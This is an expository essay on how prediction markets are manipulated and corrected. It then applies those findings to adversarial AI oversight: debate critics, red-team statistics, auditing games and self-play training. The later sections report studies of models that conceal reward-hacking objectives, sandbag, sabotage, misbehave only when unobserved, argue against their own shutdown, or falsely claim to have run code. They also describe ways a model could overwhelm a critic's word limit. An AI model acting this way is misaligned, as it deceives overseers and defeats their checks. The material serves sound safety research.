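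A manipulator can still move a price. In the example, an order of 75 moves it by 3. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson distinguishes two cases. If everyone else's actions stay the same, a manipulator who buys more pushes the price higher. But if others expect manipulators, they prepare for them, and prices may be better on average even though some are worse. That possible improvement is more reassuring to someone who uses hundreds of prices than to someone who has to make a single big decision.

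The argument needs several things to be true of the other traders:

- They know that manipulation is possible. If the market maker and the informed trader in the example had carried on as though the manipulator didn't exist, the typical error would have risen from 7.1 to 8.0.
- They are uncertain which way the manipulator will push. If they knew the exact order, they could subtract it, which would protect the price but give nobody a reason to do more research.
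- They can buy better information. Otherwise the larger profits attract no one who knows more.
- They have the money to trade on it. The model puts no limit on anyone's budget.

The last of these is the least realistic. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated bettors with limited funds and found that a large, biased bettor can shift the price in proportion to their share of the market's capital. The distortion lasts longer if the other bettors copy each other or learn slowly. Aggarwal and Wu (2006) question whether attracting more people who want information helps. In their model of the stock market, these people compete for shares, which makes it easier for a manipulator to trade and can make prices less accurate.

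In the model, a challenger objects when *pR* > *c*. In a market, the prize *R* grows as the price gets further from the truth, so traders can make more money by correcting a larger manipulation. In an AI debate, the designer fixes the prize in advance, and the opponent usually gets no more for exposing an outrageous lie than for exposing a small one.

### Attempts that failed

In 2006, Hanson and Oprea tested part of the theory in a laboratory with David Porter. Their asset could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount that it would not pay and the rest learned the other, so the traders collectively had enough information to identify the correct amount. In some sessions, a few traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it, and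 the manipulation had no effect.

This supports the claim that traders can discount a bias they know about, but it doesn't test what happens when they are unsure of the bias's direction. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) points out that the manipulators also had a weak incentive, because they all benefited from a higher price and each would have preferred that the others pay to raise it. A follow-up by Oprea and colleagues in 2007 added observers who had to guess the asset's value from the trading. Some traders received a bonus for each observer who guessed a particular value. These traders tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

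Racetracks offer a cheap way to run the experiment with real bettors, because the odds depend on how people divide their money among the horses, and bets can be canceled. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000, later canceled them, and compared each horse with another that had similar odds but received no such bet. The bets visibly moved the odds until they were canceled. They also drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

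Camerer removed the bets himself, so this is not another case of traders correcting a price. The experiment tested whether other people would take a large bet as a sign that somebody knew something. An earlier version, Camerer (1996), concluded that they had not. The published paper is more tentative and suggests that some bettors did read information into the bets and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. The reactions might not cancel out at a track with a different mix of bettors.

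Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, provide the best direct evidence that traders undo manipulation. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Market, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. Each trade favoured the Democrat or the Republican depending on a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index, so the trades contained no information about the election. They took place late in the evening, when few people were watching and a false price was most likely to last. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets.

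Reversion is the share of a manipulated price change that later trades undo. The price of the contract under attack rose by about 4% in the first half hour. Reversion was 50% after two hours and reached 100% within twelve hours.

The Iowa exchange offered two kinds of contract on the same election. One paid according to a candidate's share of the vote, and the other paid if the candidate got the most votes. Seven of the attacks targeted only one kind of contract. If other traders had thought these trades reflected news, they would have moved the price of the other contract too, but that price barely changed. The other traders seem to have recognised the trades as uninformed, or at least doubted that they meant anything.

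These were busy markets by academic standards, with around a thousand active investors who could all read the same polls. A $500 limit on each person's investment also stopped any manipulator from persisting. Prices may not revert as quickly elsewhere. A later field experiment on 817 markets found effects that lasted for weeks.

Rhode and Strumpf also collected newspaper reports of election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 prices, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and newspapers accused them 46 times of doing it to make a candidate look stronger. In 19 of these cases, somebody had supposedly bet enough to shift the odds. The others involved sham bets between allies, or bluffs, where a bettor offered generous odds and withdrew them as soon as anyone accepted.

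In presidential races, the price moved by nearly 3.5 points out of 100 on the day of an alleged attack and was back in its earlier range two days later. But in the combined figures for all races, prices were still above their earlier range five days after attacks in favour of Democrats, which suggests that manipulation lasted longer in state and city contests.

The data include only attacks that somebody noticed and a newspaper reported, so they may miss successful manipulations that looked like ordinary news. Rhode and Strumpf also acknowledge that some of the alleged manipulation may have been a response to real information.

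On 15 October 2004, a single trader on TradeSports, an online exchange, sold contracts on George W. Bush's re-election so heavily that the price fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Three minutes after the attack ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. Anyone who had sold during the attack and then bought the contracts back would have lost over 10% of their money. After an attack in September pushed the price down by 13 points, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

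The October attack may have worked even though traders quickly corrected the price. It cost about $20,000 and was covered in the national press, including the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf concede that the attack succeeded if the trader wanted publicity. Fast correction protects people who look at the price later, but not those who have already acted on it.

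### A manipulator with better information

Deck and colleagues studied what happens when a manipulator cares only about misleading people. They gave the manipulator almost every advantage they could think of.

Eight traders each started every three-minute period with 300 units of experimental money and traded shares that were equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Each trader saw a private signal that was right two times out of three. A separate group of forecasters could not trade, but watched the market and bet on the outcome. In 16 of the 20 periods of one treatment, a manipulator who knew the true value of the shares joined in with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The researchers paid the manipulator only for the amount that forecasters bet on the wrong outcome, not for trading profits.

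Deck and colleagues compared the average price with what a share would have been worth to someone who could see all eight signals. The correlation between the two was 0.69 without manipulators and 0.59 in a second group, where traders had extra cash. In the treatment with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price was useless as a guide to value. Forecasters who had taken part before did no better than chance, and novices did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the truth.

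In Kyle's model, a manipulator loses money to better-informed traders, which rewards them for correcting the price. Here, the manipulators instead made a trading profit in almost 70% of their periods, and the ordinary traders lost 9% of their starting money on average when a manipulator was present.

The traders' limited information explains this result. A trader with a favourable signal should value a share at 67, and one with an unfavourable signal at 33. If the price is 55, neither can be at all sure that it is wrong. With six favourable signals out of eight, a share is worth about 94, but no single trader can see that. Only the manipulator knows the answer. Larger potential profits could not fix this, because nobody could buy a better signal and no outsider could join. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders having both more information and the money to trade on it, and the other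 traders in this experiment were short of both.

In the Iowa market, Rhode and Strumpf's trades came from somebody with no special knowledge and made up 2% of the volume. The other investors had hours to respond, and new ones could log on the next morning. In the laboratory, the same eight people had only three minutes to trade before the period ended. The 2006 experiment also used a small group of traders, but its manipulators knew no more than anyone else, everybody knew which way they would push the price, and they had to bear their own trading losses.

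Deck and colleagues ran each treatment with only one group of traders, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.02 may partly reflect the particular people involved. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the finding that manipulation can succeed under these conditions.

Some information survived even in this market. The manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but placed only 22% of the standing offers to buy and sell (bids and asks). Offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy by a wider margin when the shares were worthless than when they were worth 100. The most successful forecasters followed these offers, and the least successful followed the price. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, also found that people forecast better when they could watch every bid, ask and trade than when they saw only a summary of the prices. An observer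 who suspects manipulation may therefore do better to look at how the contest went than at its result.

An AI debate is more like this laboratory than the Iowa market, because no outsider with better information can step in and the argument stops after a set number of turns. Two copies of the same model start with equal knowledge, but a critic weaker than the system it criticises is like a trader with one unreliable signal.

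Even Deck and colleagues' market had one protection against manipulation that a debate lacks. Its shares paid out according to the truth, which the manipulator could not change, and not according to a judge's verdict. A trader who can move the figure that settles a contract, such as a closing price, need not expect to lose money by trading against the truth.

### When people stop trusting the price

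A corrected price is of little use to someone who doesn't believe it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan designed an experiment to measure trust in prices separately from the effect of manipulation on them.

Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four "managers", and ran for 14 periods. In each period, one of three states was true. Four traders learned that one of the other two states was false, and the other four learned that the remaining one was false, so the traders could identify the true state by combining their information. They had two minutes to trade three securities, one for each state. The managers saw the prices of all the trades and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 units if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it didn't, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo. A manager should therefore vote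 for a policy only if at least 62.5% sure that it is right.

In some periods, two of the traders were manipulators, who would each get 1,000 if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

The manipulators made prices less accurate, but did much less damage than those in Deck and colleagues' experiment. Without manipulators, the security for the true state had the highest price in well over 90% of markets. With them, the figure was 75% when everyone knew about them and 68% otherwise. This fits the difference in design, since Choo and colleagues' manipulators made up a quarter of the traders, had no extra money, and knew only as much as the others in their group. Knowing about the manipulators helped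 the other traders a little, as Hanson and Oprea would expect, but not enough to undo the damage.

In periods when there were no manipulators but people thought there might be, the highest price pointed to the true state in 95% of markets, slightly more often than when everyone knew there were no manipulators. A manager who voted for the policy with the highest price would have earned 374 on average. Surprisingly, the managers' actual votes were worth only 237. Many chose the status quo, and some voted against the market.

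When manipulators were present, the managers' votes earned less than the 100 they would have got by always choosing the status quo. They would have made a profit by following the highest price. They could sensibly have checked how far the highest price was above the second highest. When it was at least four times as high, it matched the true state in 25 of 28 markets with manipulators. But managers who knew about the manipulators voted against the highest price 30% of the time, compared with 8% when they knew there were none. Caution alone can't explain this, because a cautious manager would have chosen the status quo.

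The judge in an adversarial check can therefore fail by being too suspicious as well as too gullible. A judge who knows that one side may be lying has good reason to discount what it hears, but might also discount a sound objection. In the earlier inequality, suspicion lowers *q*, the chance of upholding an unsound objection, but may also lower *p*, the chance of upholding a sound one. If *p* falls far enough, honest challengers no longer have a reason to object.

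Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who can trade, partly to reduce manipulation and partly so that decision-makers would trust the price. In their study, telling everyone that the market contained no manipulators raised the value of the managers' votes from 237 to 312, even though the prices indicated the true state no more often than before. An explicit safeguard can therefore be useful even where traders would have kept the price accurate without it, as long as the people who rely on the price know about the safeguard.

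## Thin markets, where manipulation lasts

The Iowa election market had around a thousand traders, who undid false prices within twelve hours. Most questions attract far fewer people. In a thin market, which has few active and informed traders, small trades move the price and there may be nobody to move it back.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested hundreds of small markets on Manifold, a website where users write most of the questions and trade in a play currency called mana. During the experiment, users could convert mana into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar, and the site ranked them by their earnings. Manifold's prices are still fairly accurate. Events priced at 40% have happened about 40% of the time.

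### Small pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 markets with at least 10 traders each and 27 on average. For each market, they were equally likely to buy shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, push the price down by 5 points, or leave it alone. No push cost more than 200 mana, or $2. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

The gap between the raised prices and the lowered ones started at 10 points. It was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so only 44% of it had closed after two months. The 60-day gap has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so it is clearly above zero.

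The choice of which prices to raise was random, so news about the events is very unlikely to explain the gap. Historical records of election betting don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows where those prices would have gone without the attacks.

### Why traders left the prices wrong

Rasooly and Rozzi also built a model of how a price recovers. In its basic version, 11 traders have 100 units of money each, and their estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55, which costs about 106 units under the model's pricing rule, slightly more than any one trader has. The traders respond by betting more against the event or less on it. Even if nobody changes their mind, this reverses only 40% of the push.

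Manipulation lasts partly because correcting a price is risky. Under the model's assumed attitude to risk, a trader with 100 units who thinks the event has a 50% chance would stake at most about 9 of them against a price of 55, and less as the price fell back. More traders bring more money for corrections. With 61 traders instead of 11, reversion rises from 40% to 82%.

The traders may also learn from the price, which is usually reasonable because a price often contains information. In the model, each trader's new belief is

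λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief,

where λ measures how much the trader defers to the market. Suppose λ is 0.4. A trader who thought the chance was 50% sees a price of 55 and now thinks it is 52%. The price seems wrong by 3 points instead of 5, so the trader bets less against it. Reversion falls to 33% when λ is 0.4 and to 16% when it is 0.8. If traders defer completely, the false price stays where it is. The manipulator has partly persuaded the people who should have corrected the error.

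The profit from correcting a manipulated price was also so small that few people would research a question to earn it. Suppose someone spent the full 200 mana pushing up a Manifold market that stood at 50%. Under the site's pricing rule, a trader who knew the right price and moved the market all the way back would make a little under 10 mana on average, or less than 10 cents.

The model implies that prices should recover faster where there are more traders, more trading, or some other source of estimates. The third of these applied to about 9% of the questions, which also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site. The results after one week all point the expected way:

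| Kind of market | Reversion in these markets | Reversion in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign these features at random either, so busy markets may recover faster for some other reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, reversion after a week was only 37%.

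The main experiment used play money, but a small follow-up gives no sign that real money made traders more vigilant. Between September 2024 and February 2025, Manifold also ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial gap of 8 points shrank to 4.6 after six days. This was a faster recovery than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, reversion was 43% with real money and 51% with play money.

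Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their effects on prices lasted partly because they were small. A move from 40 to 45 looks like an ordinary change of opinion, whereas the fall in George W. Bush's price from 54 to 10 in three minutes did not. Larger price changes might fade more quickly, but the experiment did not vary their size enough to show this. Rasooly and Rozzi also traded only once in each market, and a determined manipulator could trade repeatedly.

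A market with larger sums at stake would not necessarily be safer. Moving the price by 5 points costs more in such a market, but so does moving it back. The correction will come only if someone who disagrees with the price has enough money and is willing to risk it.

### Being right without the money to prove it

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that in practice it almost always needs capital and is usually risky, whereas the textbook version involves neither capital nor risk.

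"The Limits of Arbitrage" gives the example of a contract on German government bonds that trades at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks when the two prices meet. But the exchanges require deposits of 6,500 marks, and if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must deposit another 5,000. A trader who doesn't have the money may be forced to close the trade at a loss, despite being right that the prices would meet.

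Many of these traders also invest other people's money. Their clients can't easily judge the strategy, so they judge it by its results. Shleifer and Vishny illustrate the problem with an asset that is worth 1, as everyone will eventually learn. Pessimistic investors would push its price down to 0.70, but professional traders spend 0.20 on it and hold the price at 0.90. The pessimism then deepens, and would by itself take the price down to 0.60. The professionals lose 15% of their money, and their clients withdraw a further 3% of the original sum, so the professionals have to sell some of their holdings and the price drops to 0.76. The potential profit on each unit has risen from 0.10 to 0.24, but the traders who know this are having to sell.

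Traders can profit more from correcting a larger pricing error, which should protect a market against gross manipulation. But the price movement that widens the error can also use up the money of the traders who would correct it. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that some funds stop clients from withdrawing, and that new traders could bring in fresh money. But they expect few newcomers because this kind of trading takes specialised knowledge.

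A trader probably exploited this during the 2012 US presidential election. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses the record of every trade in the election market run by Intrade, an online exchange. The market had 6,300 accounts. One trader, whom the paper calls Trader B, bet consistently on Mitt Romney and lost almost $6.9 million. In the last two weeks, Trader B supplied about a third of all the money bet on Romney.

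By the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade had standing orders to buy over 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar and to sell over 35,000 Barack Obama contracts at 70 to 71 cents. The trading records show that Trader B had placed most of them. Obama's price rose that evening on Betfair, a rival exchange, but on Intrade it stayed near 70 for hours. Obama contracts were a bargain at that price, but at 7:30pm it would have taken over $100,000 to buy all those on offer at about 70, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. Trader B spent more than $375,000 over the next 90 minutes, then paused at about 9pm. Obama's price promptly jumped to the Betfair level.

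Obama contracts had already been 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair for months. If they cost 65 cents on Intrade and 72 on Betfair, a trader could back Obama on Intrade and bet against him on Betfair, paying 93 cents for a guaranteed dollar. The gap stayed open, though. The trade tied up money on both exchanges and in two currencies, and Betfair took 2% to 5% of winnings.

Rothschild and Sethi can't prove that Trader B meant to manipulate the price. B may simply have expected Romney to win, although the same bet was cheaper on Betfair. Or B may have wanted insurance against some other loss, but the stock market barely responded to the election that year, so the bets would have been poor insurance for a broad holding of shares. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that B hoped to keep up donations, morale and turnout for Romney. They doubt this worked, because people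 already suspected manipulation and could compare Intrade with Betfair.

Intrade's market had 6,300 accounts, but the largest 1% of traders accounted for 67% of its volume. It was thin on election night because the traders who disagreed with B could not raise enough money in time. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that capped each person's stake at a few thousand dollars or less. Some newer exchanges allow positions worth millions, so a market that could absorb one manipulator's trades may not be able to absorb those of a manipulator with much more money.

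### What one more trader changes

Sometimes a single opponent might be enough. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) studies markets that help somebody choose between options. Suppose a manager will hire developer A or developer B, and runs one market on whether A would finish the project on time and another on whether B would. The manager hires the developer whose market has the higher price, then cancels the other market and refunds its traders, since nobody will ever know how that developer would have done.

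This lets an expert mislead the manager at no cost. Suppose A's price is 60 and B's is 80, and an expert thinks the right prices are 70 and 80. B's price is already correct, so the expert can't profit from correcting it. But the expert can buy A until its price reaches 70 and sell B until its price falls below 70. The manager then hires A, so the expert expects a profit on A and loses nothing on the misleading trades in B.

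In the first experiment, 398 participants each traded alone against an automated market maker. They traded on two urns that each held 32 or 68 black balls out of 100, and they knew exactly what was in both. Under the simplest rule, a computer drew a ball from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the other market. When participants had a reason to mislead the computer, their pricing errors across the two markets were about 6 points larger than the roughly 33 points seen when the computer drew from both urns. Across all rounds, the worse urn ended with the higher price 22% of the time under this rule, compared with 17% when the computer drew from both.

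To guard against this, theorists had proposed making the decision partly random so that lying carries a risk. In the experiment, this did not reduce manipulation, and the added randomness led the computer to choose the worse urn 40% of the time.

In a second experiment, each trader shared the markets with one other trader who had the same information. Pushing down the price of the better urn was now risky, because the other trader could buy at the low price and push it back up. Teschner and colleagues detected no manipulation and concluded that the second trader had eliminated it.

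The data don't establish quite that much. The estimated effect of the incentive to manipulate was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5, so the result is also consistent with an effect of 6 points, as in the first experiment. Prices were also less accurate with two traders than in the first experiment, perhaps because participants now had a time limit as well as an opponent. It is still plausible that an opponent deters this kind of lie, but the opponent in this experiment knew the exact truth and could act on it immediately, unlike most traders on Manifold.

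### When the other traders aren't real

It can be hard to tell from outside how many traders a market has. In wash trading, accounts that belong to one person, or to people working together, trade with each other. This raises trading volume although nobody has taken on any real risk. US law prohibits the practice, but an exchange that doesn't check its users' identities will struggle to stop it.

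In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for wash trading on Polymarket, a large prediction market whose public trade records identify traders only by anonymous "wallets". Their algorithm first scores each wallet by how consistently it closes the positions it opens. Honest traders do this too, so the algorithm then repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score towards the scores of the wallets it trades with. Scores stay high only in groups of wallets that almost always close their positions and trade mainly with each other.

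By this measure, nearly 25% of all Polymarket trading from November 2022 to October 2025 looked like wash trading, and 14% of its 1.26 million wallets appeared to engage in it. The share of trading reached almost 60% in December 2024 and fell below 5% by May 2025. Over the whole period, it was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

These are estimates, because there is no list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. But some of the groups contained tens of thousands of wallets, and direct transfers of money between wallets were further evidence that they had common owners. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs, using a different method, had estimated that wash trading made up around a third of the volume in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market.

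Most of these traders probably didn't care about the price. Polymarket charged no fees, and users expected it to give its most active customers a new digital currency. Sirolly told Beyoud (2025) in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* that peaks in wash trading were more likely to coincide with rumours about this currency than with news about the events.

The false volume still misleads anyone who uses it to judge the price. People take heavy trading as a sign that many others have examined a question and put money on the answer. On Manifold, recent trading was also the clearest sign that a market would recover after someone pushed its price. On Polymarket, anyone looking for that sign could mistake a few people trading with themselves for a crowd that would notice an error.

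### Thin checks on AI

Nobody has measured how thin an adversarial check on an AI system is, so applying these findings to AI is an inference. But a check with several critics could have the same weakness as a market full of linked wallets.

Suppose a model always misses the same half of all errors and has a 60% chance of finding each of the others whenever it searches. One critic built on this model catches 30% of errors. Ten copies searching separately catch almost 50%, and adding more hardly helps. Ten critics that each caught 30% of errors independently would together catch 97%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the number of critics is a poor guide to how many errors they will catch unless their mistakes differ. Critics from different developers might differ more than copies do, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

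A critic also needs some way to judge a claim other than the claim itself. If it reads a confident answer before thinking about the question, it may be partly persuaded, much as a Manifold trader may be by a false price, particularly if the error is small and plausible. A designer could have the critic work out its own answer first. Better still, the critic could run the program under review, or search for documents that the other model did not select. These would give it an independent check, as Metaculus seems to have done for some of Manifold's traders.

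Finally, the critic needs enough computing time and enough words to make its objections. Kenton and colleagues had good reason to limit their critic to between 50 and 150 words, but a critic with 150 words can't contest every doubtful claim in a long report. A model could exploit this limit by making more claims than its critic has room to answer, much as Trader B offered more contracts than the other traders could buy.

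Training could also weaken a critic in the way that clients weaken a fund. If a judge keeps rejecting a certain kind of sound objection, a critic that learns from the verdicts will stop making it. The critic would then raise no objections on the subjects where the judge is most often wrong. Penalizing the critic for failed objections, which discourages spurious ones, would speed this up. A partial remedy is to include some training questions with known answers and reward the critic on those for being right, whatever the judge decides.

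## Red teams against blue teams

A critic may have too little time, too few words or too small a reward to look hard for errors. An organisation can remove these limits by funding a red team of people or models to attack a system for as long as the budget lasts, but the team may still be unable to find the flaws that matter. Some red teams probe a finished model before its release. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it, so the organisers know the right answer. Some researchers also train an attacker model and a defender model against each other so that both improve.

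### What a clean result is worth

If a red team gets a model to do something harmful and others can reproduce the result, that proves the model can do it. Finding nothing is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no flaws doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there had been one.

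Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong this evidence is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of some kind of request, and a red team sends 520 requests without getting a single harmful answer. If *a* is the higher rate, *b* the lower one and *n* the number of requests, this clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

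((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))^*n*.

The multiplier here is about 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.77 and the odds hardly change. Cutting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean requests in the first case and about 4,600 in the second. For a harm that occurs once in a million requests, it would take over 4 million.

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend safety tests against people who dismiss them. When a harm would be common, its absence from a test is strong evidence against it. A model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three. A single harmful answer proves that the model can fail, but it favours the lower rate, so it doesn't show that the model fails often.

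A skilful search needs fewer attempts. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. In the 0.1% case, the same reduction takes about 4,400 clean requests. But if the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence either way. So a high attack success rate doesn't show that a red team is good at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones.

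The calculation for individual requests also assumes that the requests are roughly independent. Fifty rewordings of one idea don't count as fifty separate tests, and if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, thousands of clean answers may provide little more information than one.

Deployed models receive far more requests than any red team can send. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 100,000, but that failure will happen about ten times in a million requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests that found none. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. They take the ten riskiest requests and extrapolate from how the risk rises among them. When they used 900 requests to forecast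 the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They assume that the test requests resemble the real ones, so their method cannot predict failures on a kind of request that nobody sampled.

### Auditing games

An auditing game measures more directly what a search would miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

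The blue team in the sandbagging game did much worse. Taylor and colleagues gave it 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three innocent models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had given the innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious. The blue team based its accusations on suspicion rather than on a flaw that anyone could reproduce.

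In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer could use this kind of training to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

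Anthropic gave its auditors an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two models that were not saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. Using these transcripts, a human auditor classified all five models correctly in under two hours.

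A red team can find a flaw and still fail to report it. The agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its own report, although it had collected clear evidence against the other two and had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. The overall summary and average scores obscured this evidence because even the innocent models misbehaved fairly often. The human found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

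AuditBench has a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training taught the models not to confess. An AI agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The run succeeds if any guess is right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised in training for confessing. On these, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

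These rates probably overstate how well real audits would work. An auditor with ten suspicions would have to investigate each one. Every AuditBench model also has a planted flaw, so the success rate includes no penalty for flagging models without one.

The agent's success rate fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of tests by another auditing system. In runs where it read them, it asked the target model only about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The summaries mostly came from a narrow set of scenarios, so relying on them narrowed the agent's search.

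In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. When they applied it to the models from the sandbagging game, 33.0% of the answers described something like sandbagging. So did 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models that were not sandbagging, so such an answer is a useful clue but not proof.

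They also applied the add-on to a reconstruction of the model that Marks and colleagues had used. It increased the number of planted behaviours revealed from 2 to 16, out of 52, but never revealed the objective behind them.

### Flaws with an unknown trigger

A model may misbehave only in a situation that no auditor thinks to test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One left out obvious risks, and another argued against its own shutdown. The researchers ran ten kinds of probe 100 times each on every model and could not distinguish these five from well-behaved controls.

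They then tested each model by training it on blatant examples of a behaviour, while letting the training change only a small fraction of the parameters it would normally adjust. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it faster than the controls. The fraction mattered because no model learned the behaviour when too few parameters could change, and every model did when too many could.

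The test also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After training that changed 5% of the adjustable parameters, it showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to elicit from the model.

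With this method, the auditor no longer has to guess when a model misbehaves, but still has to guess how. The guess can be inexact, since examples merely related to the planted behaviour were enough on seven AuditBench models. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Attackers and defenders that learn together

A red team that reports flaws for others to fix is always testing a version of the model that is about to change. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead train the attacker and defender at the same time, with one model playing both roles. The attacker rewrites requests to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. The defender answers, and a separate judge model decides whether the request and the answer were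 harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender loses reward for giving a harmful answer or for refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this game, every prompt gets a safe answer at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The judge gives each answer a score between −1 and 1, where anything below 0 is unsafe and a refusal scores 0. The defender's goal is a high score and the attacker's is a low one. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below 0. The attacker would then gain by changing strategy, which can't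 happen at equilibrium.

*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In both cases, "safe" means safe according to the judge's scores, so the guarantee would not cover unsafe answers that the judge fails to detect.

The proof also assumes that the attacker would switch to any prompt that worked better. But an attacker in training learns from the prompts it has tried, so once one trick works reliably, there is little pressure to find another. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 known tactics. In 10,000 such attacks, each of the other 34 tactics would appear about 40 times on average. Surviving all 10,000 would therefore be little evidence of how a defender handles most tactics.

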